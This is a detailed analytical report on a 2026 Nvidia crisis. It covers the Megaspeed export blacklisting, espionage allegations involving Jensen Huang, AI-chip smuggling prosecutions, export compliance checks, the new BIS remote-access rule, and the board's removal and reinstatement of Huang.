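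BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six are affiliated with Megaspeed, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). As a subsidiary of a Chinese company, Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips. BIS gave the same reason for listing all seven companies and did not describe a link between Apex and Megaspeed, though listing them together may suggest that officials see one.

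Diversion remains a serious suspicion, but neither of the two governments that have investigated it for well over a year has established that it happened. Investigators still lack a comparison of what Megaspeed received with what it has now. The census could provide one if the company lets them check the result.

### The quarrel over blacklisting Megaspeed

Nvidia's no-sell list is private, whereas an Entity List entry is public and applies to every seller. In the seventeen months between Nvidia's decision and Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List, a server maker or reseller that didn't know of Nvidia's doubts could legally have kept supplying the company, provided it had no other reason for suspicion.

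On 11 November, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed at the White House. Two days later, the day after Huang resigned, Bessent made his complaint about Megaspeed on television, though a CBS News video headline referred only to a "China-linked firm".

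Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed for months (Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC. He also complained that Trump had made clear China should get no Nvidia chip better than the H100. That was an odd standard to invoke, because the administration had opened the way for sales of the newer H200 in January.

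Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took Bessent to mean that only Commerce had the power to act. But an interagency committee decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under those rules, State, Defense and the Treasury could have outvoted the other two. Commerce can probably still delay a listing it dislikes, because it chairs the committee and BIS publishes the rules, and that may be what Bessent meant by the pen.

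Trump defended Lutnick, saying that he understood both sides and that Lutnick was being careful not to upset China. This is a diplomatic reason for delay and has no bearing on whether Megaspeed was innocent. The criminal investigation is a possible but not very convincing second reason. Prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alarm a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was under scrutiny because BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025.

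The joint statement of 17 November reads partly as a reply to Bessent. Commerce and Justice said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, and they praised Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick. But Commerce also said that its new rule on remote use was "written by and at the direction" of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely say that about their own rules, and it suggests that the quarrel was still going on.

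Republican Senator Pete Ricketts added to the pressure by proposing a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed and would have imposed restrictions in the meantime. Commerce acted the following Monday, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS had left out a footnote, used in its previous listings aimed at AI chips, that extends the licence requirement to chips made abroad with American technology. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made, and a Commerce official explained that the general rules for advanced chips already covered foreign production.

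The government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but a salesperson who checked the company against the Entity List at any time before 23 November 2026 would have found nothing. This delay is more important for Nvidia's directors than the footnote, because it means the oversight committee can't assume that an unlisted customer is safe.

### Whether Chinese intelligence targeted Huang

The suspicion of espionage grew out of the chip-smuggling investigation. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that surveillance of Alice Huang in that investigation had revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang, and that American intelligence agencies had determined she was feeding information to Beijing. The newspaper later reported that she had been in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year during the relationship. The Financial Times also reported on intelligence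 assessments linking her to Chinese intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026).

These reports are specific, and two newspapers with good sources published the central allegation. But the public has only press accounts of the intelligence assessments, and such assessments are judgments based on evidence that may be incomplete. Outsiders can't tell how confident the agencies were, or whether they relied on intercepted messages, an informant or a pattern of contacts.

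The reports also fit more than one explanation. An intelligence service might have sent Alice Huang to approach Jensen Huang, or the relationship might have begun on its own and the service then took an interest in what she could learn. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist intelligence work, and the head of a company buying billions of dollars' worth of American chips would have interested the service anyway. If the relationship began on its own, Nvidia would still have had a security problem, but screening the people who approach its chief executive might not have prevented it. Nvidia's investigating committee is examining whether Jensen Huang was the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to the board's statement in AP's *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026).

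China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called them unfounded. Singapore's statement supports neither side, because its police never investigated Alice Huang for espionage. Her lack of candour with the police was about her role in the company.

Jensen Huang told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with the board's inquiry. Trump said that Huang had told him he had no idea she was an alleged spy, and Huang has since given an account under oath. If he is telling the truth, that doesn't count against the claim that she targeted him, since an intelligence service would naturally want him not to know.

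The Justice Department has been looking into the relationship. Trump said on 8 November that the FBI was investigating but did not describe the investigation's scope. A trial is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Bloomberg has reported that Alice Huang is in China with the government's knowledge, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

### Whether secrets or favours passed

If Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, how much it mattered depends on what it was. Jensen Huang knew about Nvidia's future chips, which customers would get scarce chips, and what he had discussed with Trump, whom he had lobbied to loosen the limits on sales to China. Beijing might have valued an early account of those talks more than a chip design, which is hard to use without the factories to make it. The summaries of the Times report by AP and China Money Network say that information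 passed but do not identify any particular secret.

The main evidence against the suspicion is the board's early conclusion that it had no reason to think any harm was done, which Moolenaar disputed. The directors announced this conclusion along with the inquiry, so it can't have rested on the inquiry's findings. Trump later assured the directors that Huang's return would pose no threat to national security. He may have relied on intelligence that the public hasn't seen, but he had also said openly that he wanted Huang back, so his assurance is weak as independent evidence.

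Favours would leave different evidence. A chief executive could move a customer up the queue for scarce chips, discourage questions about its owners, or lend it the company's name. Megaspeed advertises a partnership with Nvidia on its website, but many cloud companies do that, and a sales team could have agreed to it without the chief executive's involvement. The public evidence does not show that Jensen Huang intervened in a Megaspeed order. To find out whether he did, the committee would need to know when the relationship began and compare that date with the orders, the allocation of chips and any messages about the customer.

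Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, while Alice Huang was still in charge, which counts against favouritism. Any protection the relationship may have given her company had ended by then. But Nvidia stopped a month after Commerce asked for its records, when continuing to sell would have been reckless.

Nvidia said the diversion claims had been "debunked." If Jensen Huang helped write or approve that statement, he was vouching for Megaspeed.

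Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might also have won Trump's approval to sell the H200 to China without any foreign influence. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from those sales, which is enough to explain why he lobbied for them.

The conflict of interest would exist even if every allegation of espionage were false. An employee who doubted Megaspeed would ordinarily have raised those doubts through executives who answered to Jensen Huang. If the relationship had begun by then, Huang had the final say on the customer and a private reason to want the doubts dropped. Because the compliance team can report directly to the oversight committee, such an employee can raise concerns without going through him.

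## Smuggled servers and the checks meant to stop them

Neither of the governments investigating Megaspeed has established that its chips went to China. But other people have admitted in American courts to smuggling Nvidia chips there, and court papers describe how they got the goods past the sellers. Preventing that is a large part of the job of the compliance team that now reports to Nvidia's oversight committee.

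### Operation Gatekeeper

Much of the deception in the smuggling investigated by Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-based investigation, took place inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme.

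Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that the two paid a supplier in North Carolina $53 million. Much of the $160 million was therefore probably orders that fell through. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Prosecutors also charged two men who were in custody and had not pleaded guilty when the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates used straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and that sellers were told the chips were for American customers or for countries where no licence was necessary. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels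 with those of a company that did not exist.

According to Newsio (2025), Nvidia responded that even sales of older products on the secondary market face "strict scrutiny and review", and promised to work with the government and customers against "second-hand smuggling". Second-hand sales are only part of the problem, because a straw purchaser can also buy new chips from an authorised reseller. The charges don't depend on whether the chips were new.

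Three months after Hsu's plea, BIS began considering licences to export the same models to China. That doesn't excuse Hsu, who had no licence and lied about the goods, but it means a compliance team has to keep checking for smuggling even in products that Nvidia can sometimes sell to China lawfully.

### Servers from Supermicro

The largest case concerns the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Each faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

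The alleged scheme relied on a buyer in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1, which ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth were sent to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Many accounts of the case cite the $2.5 billion figure, which is the total Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have not said how much of that total, beyond the $510 million, reached China.

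Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but a court has yet to decide whether Liaw took part.

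Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. Supermicro told The Stack that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. In June, Warren questioned Huang's earlier assurances that there was no evidence of diversion. In December, Huang told senators that he believes servers with Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China.

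Liaw's seat on Supermicro's board may be the most worrying part of the case for Nvidia's directors. Supermicro had a compliance team, and prosecutors describe it as a victim of the fraud. If they are right, Liaw was helping to deceive it while serving as a director. Having the compliance team report directly to the board would have helped only if it reported to directors other than Liaw.

### How many chips

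Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, added up four federal cases and got about $974 million. Besides Houston and Supermicro, the total includes two others:

- In Tampa, Florida, a company called Janford Realtor allegedly served as the buyer for chips bound for China. The group exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and agents stopped 50 H200s.
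- In Los Angeles, Greg Lui stands accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. An FBI official said that he had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). His company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly made the shipments in 2023 and 2024 (CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026)).

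The $974 million total combines different kinds of figures. The Houston figure includes attempts, the Tampa figure is money received, and most of the total comes from charges that no court has yet tested. A server with eight of these chips costs perhaps $300,000 to $500,000, so the total would buy very roughly 16,000 to 26,000 chips.

Independent estimates are much higher. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from public reports of smuggling and had to guess how much those reports missed, so the range is wide. Prosecutors have found a good share of the trade if the low end is right, but only a small part of it if the middle estimate is.

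Smuggling has continued with newer products. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and alleged that 74 of them had entered China.

The risk of prison may not deter everyone. The maximum sentence for violating the export control law is 20 years, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

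### Checking the buyer and its owners

A seller's first defence is to look up the buyer, as BIS recommends.

The checks should have stopped both Janford Realtor, in the Tampa case, and Hao Global. Janford had never completed a real-estate deal, according to prosecutors, and a property company has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips. Hao Global placed orders worth $160 million, though Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

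But the seller in North Carolina dealt with Hao Global, and Nvidia may never have heard of that company. Nvidia can screen only the companies it knows about. To reach the rest, it has to require its resellers and server makers to run the same checks, ask them for their customers' names, and stop supplying any that refuse. Resellers have some reason to resist, because Nvidia could use the names to sell to those customers directly.

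Screening works badly against straw purchasers, who can be real companies with a clean record. Company-1 was big enough to order $2.5 billion worth of servers. A blacklist also doesn't help much with a company the government suspects but hasn't listed, which was Megaspeed's position until 23 November.

### Establishing the end user

A seller also needs to know who will use the chips, so it usually asks the buyer to sign a statement that names the end user and commits the buyer to not passing the chips on.

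Company-1 supplied papers of this kind, and prosecutors say they were false. A signed promise makes a lie easier to prosecute and gives the seller grounds to cancel later orders, but it doesn't establish who the end user is. To confirm the end user's identity, the seller needs evidence from somebody other than the buyer, such as the data centre's landlord or electricity company.

Electricity is a particularly good test because it is hard to fake on this scale. In August 2025, Supermicro's staff counted 2,107 servers that Company-1 had supposedly kept. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 would need around 21 megawatts, before cooling. Few buildings in Southeast Asia have that much power available, and their operators can confirm whether the buyer is a customer.

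The servers were in a rented warehouse, which was a reason for doubt because AI chips lose value quickly and a cloud company earns nothing from equipment in storage. Delays in building a data centre can explain a few months of storage, but they would not easily explain why a buyer kept placing large orders.

### Inspecting the servers

Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 units in its August audit, but the total included non-working replicas. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were still in use when the Commerce Department inspected that December. Sun and another broker had moved serial-number labels onto them beforehand, and Sun answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

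Matching serial numbers against sales records would be a sensible way to check Megaspeed's servers, provided the inspector switches the machines on rather than relying on the numbers on their stickers. A working Nvidia chip carries its own electronic identity, which a replica can't supply.

An inspector doesn't need to switch on all 2,107 servers. If one in ten is a fake and the inspector picks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, so the inspector has about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. If most are fakes, the first few checked will almost certainly include one. The check depends on the inspector choosing the machines and the buyer not knowing the choice in advance.

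Who does the inspecting also matters. According to EconoTimes, the indictment alleges that one Supermicro auditor was away during the count, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. An outside firm that answers to the directors would have less reason to be friendly with a customer. Nvidia's oversight committee could ask for such inspections without waiting for the government to suspect anyone.

Government inspectors have an advantage because a buyer that refuses them risks losing access to American technology, but BIS has few people to send. For years, one export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. In December 2026, a compliance specialist told Bloomberg Technology that enforcement in China and Southeast Asia had lacked resources under successive administrations, and that the Commerce Department needed more money for unannounced checks on major customers, according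 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* (2026). The December 2025 inspection illustrates the need for unannounced checks, because the people involved knew it was coming and had time to prepare.

Even an honest and thorough inspection describes a single day. A buyer can pass it in March and ship the servers in April.

### Warning signs in orders

Besides the red flags that BIS publishes, sales staff may notice other possible signs of smuggling, such as a customer who has no technical questions, never asks for support or will pay almost any price for delivery.

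In the Supermicro case, Liaw wrote "Let us run fast before May 13!" to an executive about an order for 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the indictment. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirements, was due to take effect in the middle of that month. The $510 million in diverted servers moved in the weeks around the same date. Many honest customers were probably hurrying too, so a jump in orders before a deadline is a reason to look more closely, but not proof of wrongdoing.

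Some people around Liaw seem to have seen the danger. In March 2025 the executive sent him a news article about chip smugglers and wrote that he was "very concerned". In August a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw replied with crying emojis and, prosecutors allege, carried on. If a jury accepts that account, the messages would be strong evidence that he knew what he was doing.

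Nvidia would not have seen any of this, because the supplier's executive and the supplier's customers were talking on encrypted apps. Nvidia could see how many chips Supermicro ordered and, if it asked, might have learned that many of them were going to one little-known buyer. Software can search order records for such patterns, but someone still has to be willing to delay a very large sale because of one.

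### Software that reports a chip's location

Nvidia is developing software to track its chips around the world. When the company described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, and it estimated a chip's location partly from how long the chip took to respond to Nvidia's servers.

The method depends on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and gets the chip's reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay a reply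 even from a nearby chip.

Checking the servers' locations by their response times could have exposed the Supermicro scheme months before the audit. The replicas could not have responded, and the real servers, in China, would have responded too slowly. The compliance team would have had a list of about 2,000 machines that had never reported from the buyer's stated location.

But it would have worked only if Company-1 had installed the software, and a smuggler has every reason not to. Nvidia could make installation a condition of sale. Some legitimate customers, such as banks and defence contractors, keep their servers off the public internet, so a server's failure to report wouldn't by itself prove anything against a buyer. Inspectors could still concentrate on the servers that don't report, which would be a much better use of their time than choosing data centres at random.

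Location checks can also hurt sales, because customers in any country might worry that a chip reporting its location to an American company could report other things too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Location software also can't detect remote use. If an engineer in Shanghai rents chips near Kuala Lumpur, the software will correctly show that the chips are near Kuala Lumpur.

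### The rule of 16 November

BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that addressed both routes, by freight and by internet. It took effect on 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. But the scandal had become public only 18 days earlier, and the rule is long and technical, so officials had probably drafted much of it before then.

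The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds licence requirements to the older ones for China. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. This requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed group that contains China.

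Another change applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. Data centres that are linked and share their work count as one, which should stop an operator from avoiding the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between several buildings.

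| Transaction | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ships H200s to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | No licence, unless Nvidia knows of a forbidden user or use | Licence needed |
| Nvidia ships H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No licence, with the same exception | No licence, but the exporter must report it |
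| Nvidia ships 1,000 H200s to a data centre in Japan, knowing that a Chinese AI company will rent them all | In general, no licence | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| The same data centre will use them only for a Chinese online shop's product recommendations | In general, no licence | Exempt from the new data-centre requirement |
| A data centre in Malaysia already rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company | In general, no licence | Must obtain one within 90 days to continue |

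The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers must also get a licence if it later starts to serve Chinese companies on this scale. BIS has exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. That exemption may be hard to police, since a data centre doesn't necessarily know what its customers are computing.

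The destination requirement would have affected at least one of the smuggling cases. In a Los Angeles prosecution, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid when the goods left the United States, because shipments there didn't need a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes. An exporter now has to apply for a licence first, and an official can ask who the buyer is before anything ships. If Company-1 was in one of the five countries, it would have faced the same questions. False papers could still deceive the official, as they allegedly deceived Supermicro.

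The Houston case would have turned out much the same. A company in North Carolina needs no export licence to sell chips to a company in Texas, and Hsu never applied for the licence the law already required. When someone intends to break the law, an additional licence requirement helps mainly by making honest companies along the route more careful.

BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Nvidia now has to ask a cloud provider in Singapore, for example, who rents its computers, who owns those tenants and how much computing they use, and it has to keep asking for as long as it sells to the provider. The provider may regard that information as confidential, and it has a strong commercial incentive to give an optimistic answer.

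BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so some of these terms may change. Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects of the comments to include the threshold and how linked data centres count towards it.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress is considering two bills that would go further. Under the version of the AI Overwatch Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale of advanced AI chips to China or certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to try to block the sale. Congress already has a similar power over large arms exports.

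The MATCH Act would press allied countries whose companies sell chipmaking machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt export controls on them as strict as the American ones. It would affect Nvidia mainly by making it harder for Chinese competitors to manufacture chips.

Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The compliance specialist who spoke to Bloomberg Technology said both were set to go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress passes it nearly every year, so it is useful for passing measures that might not get a vote by themselves. But lawmakers often remove such additions in the final negotiations between the House and the Senate, and the president would still have to sign the final bill.

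The AI Overwatch Act would do little about smuggling directly, since people like Hsu don't apply for licences. It would mainly affect Nvidia's lawful business with China, because Congress could block a sale that BIS was ready to approve. That would be as much a global trade risk as a compliance matter for the three directors on the oversight committee.

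## Huang's resignation and return

The oversight committee probably can't stop a sale on its own, so it needs the support of the rest of Nvidia's board when a chief executive resists. The board's treatment of Jensen Huang in November was an early indication of how firm it is. Between 8 and 23 November the directors opened an investigation into Huang, parted with him, ruled out his return and then voted unanimously to take him back. The committee's three members, Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, therefore all supported his return.

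### Joon Kim's inquiry

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. In the same statement the directors said they had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. They also said that the board "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

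A board can honestly report that it knows of no harm so far, and the directors presumably wanted to reassure investors before trading resumed on Monday. Expressing confidence in Huang was a worse idea, because the investigators' most useful witnesses are likely to be Nvidia employees, who had now learned which answer the directors hoped for.

Two days later, Nvidia announced that its independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. In 2021, Kim and another lawyer led the New York attorney general's inquiry into sexual harassment complaints against Governor Andrew Cuomo, who announced his resignation a week after their report. Because the independent directors hired Kim, Huang and his executives should have no say in what he examines or how long he takes.

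The announcement was a single sentence. Nvidia set no public deadline for Kim and has promised updates "as appropriate", but has not promised to publish his findings. It did not name the directors on the investigating committee, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them also sit on the oversight committee.

The stated purpose of Kim's inquiry is to find out whether a foreign service targeted Huang, while the oversight committee is to improve Nvidia's compliance from now on. Nvidia has not publicly asked either to find out how Megaspeed came to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Kim may look into it anyway, because the board promised to examine "all available information" and Megaspeed's orders are an obvious place to look for favours. If he doesn't, that work may fall entirely to government investigators, who have less reason to tell Nvidia's directors what went wrong.

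### The resignation

The board accepted Huang's resignation three days after declaring its confidence in him. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) cites a company filing that dates the decision to 11 November. Nvidia announced it the next day. Huang resigned as president and chief executive and left the board, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent successor.

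Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, noted that the company called Huang's contributions "profound" but did not quote him, which would be strange if a founder had left happily. The board reportedly forced him out, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

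It isn't clear what changed the directors' minds in three days. The espionage reports were already public when they declared their confidence, so the explanation may lie in Huang's conduct inside the company. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (Steele, 2026) linked the resignation to a second affair, with an employee who reported directly to Huang. AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) puts the number of employees at two. Boards have parted with chief executives for that reason alone, as when Brian Krzanich resigned from Intel in 2018 after the company learned of his past consensual relationship with an employee.

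The directors may also have felt that Huang had not told them everything. When they reinstated him, they said they were satisfied with his "candor", which suggests that someone had doubted it.

Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower on 12 November, and the company's market value fell below $4 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). By midday the shares were down only about 4%. That was a modest fall for a company that had just lost its only chief executive to date, though many investors had expected the resignation and some had probably sold already.

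### Six days from refusal to reversal

On 17 November, the day Nvidia announced the oversight committee, its chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts on the quarterly earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The directors therefore seem to have set up the committee expecting Kress to run the company for a while, followed by someone new. Huang wrote online that week that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked him. The board turned him down, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

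The directors then came under intense pressure. Current and former Nvidia employees, investors and other supporters in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, signed an online petition for Huang's return. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, described a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares that week, which also hit other AI companies. Some investors feared that Nvidia's support for the rest of the industry would weaken without Huang. That fear had some basis, because Nvidia has invested in companies that buy its chips, and a new chief executive might have been less willing to continue.

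Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on 20 November that "Everyone in tech thinks the board made a huge mistake." He added that the directors themselves were not in tech, but one of them, Jones, was a former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. Founders like Graham and Musk are well placed to judge how good Huang is at running Nvidia, but they had no better access than anyone else to the evidence about espionage, which was the harder part of the decision.

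The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, before the stock market opened. NVIDIA said the directors had met with him several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. It said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Huang got back all three of his positions, but Jones stayed on as chair of the board.

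Few people had questioned Huang's ability to lead. The directors could judge his candour by talking to him, but they could have judged it much better after Kim had compared Huang's account with his messages and his colleagues' recollections. Kim had been at work for thirteen days, and such inquiries usually take months.

The directors have no intelligence service, so it made sense to ask the government about national security. How reliable the answer was depends on who gave it, since the counterintelligence officers who had followed Alice Huang would be far better judges than political appointees. Nvidia did not say which officials it had consulted or what they had told it.

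### Trump's part

Trump, who has a close personal relationship with Huang, was still calling for his return the evening before the board acted. According to the Associated Press, Trump cited Attorney General Todd Blanche's assurance that the government had no evidence of Huang breaking the law.

That is a poor test of whether somebody is a security risk. Having an affair with a person who turns out to be a spy isn't a crime, and talking carelessly in front of her about a White House meeting may not be one either. An American official can lose a security clearance over an undisclosed foreign relationship without having broken any law, because the government is trying to prevent harm and doesn't need to prove guilt. Blanche's statement, as Trump relayed it, is consistent both with Huang's being trustworthy and with his having been an unwitting source for years.

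After the announcement, Trump called it the "correct and proper decision" and said he had "convinced" the board. According to Nvidia, officials only supplied information on one question, and the directors made up their own minds. The directors could hardly have said otherwise, because Delaware law expects them to use their own judgment in the interests of the company and its shareholders.

Both accounts could be true. The directors had already met Huang several times, so they were probably reconsidering before Trump's last appeal. But Trump's wishes very likely mattered too. His administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and four days earlier it had begun requiring licences for five more countries. Even a director who cared only about Nvidia's profits would have had good reason to listen to him.

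Trump also called for Nvidia to continue its internal investigation. That gives Kim some protection, since ending the inquiry early would now be awkward for the company. But a critical report is no easier to deliver, because Trump said in the same statement that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed any risk.

### What investors were pricing

Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on 23 November, while the S&P 500 was up 5%. A 34% rise reverses a fall of about 25%, so if the rise is taken at face value, investors attributed roughly a quarter of Nvidia's value under Huang to his presence.

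That figure is probably too high. On the day he resigned, the loss at midday was only 4%. In the following days investors faced other bad news, including the new rule on remote use and the halt in shipments to China. Besides Huang's return, the good news on 23 November included the president's public endorsement of Nvidia's chief executive. Investors may have hoped that this meant gentler treatment from the officials who license the company's exports.

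The rise in Nvidia's share price is decent evidence that the reinstatement was good for shareholders, at least in the short run. It is much weaker evidence that the reinstatement was good for national security. If Nvidia's secrets or chips reach the Chinese military, most of the harm falls on the United States and its allies. Shareholders bear only the part that reaches the company through fines, tighter rules or lost sales, so a decision can raise the share price and still be bad for everybody else.

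### Whether the board had a choice

AsiaOne reports that experts criticised the directors for bringing Huang back under pressure from Trump before the independent investigation finished. A governance expert cited in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* saw a "lack of courage". But the stock analyst Dan Ives told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice" and that the technology sector needed the move.

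Ives is right that waiting had drawbacks. Shareholders were losing money every day, important engineers might have left, and investors could have voted the directors out at the next annual meeting. But the directors had options short of full reinstatement. They could have asked Kim for an interim report by a fixed date and promised to reconsider Huang then, which would have given investors some hope. They could also have brought him back with limits, for example by leaving Kress in charge of export compliance until Kim finished. Nvidia announced no such limits when it reinstated him.

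The critics have the stronger argument about timing, even if Kim eventually clears Huang, because the directors asked for an investigation to find out the answer and then acted as though they already knew it.

The Associated Press compared the episode with OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days after employees revolted. In both cases, a law firm investigated after the chief executive had returned. The OpenAI investigation finished the following March, and the company announced that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. An inquiry that reports late would plausibly tend to leave things as they are, though one case proves little.

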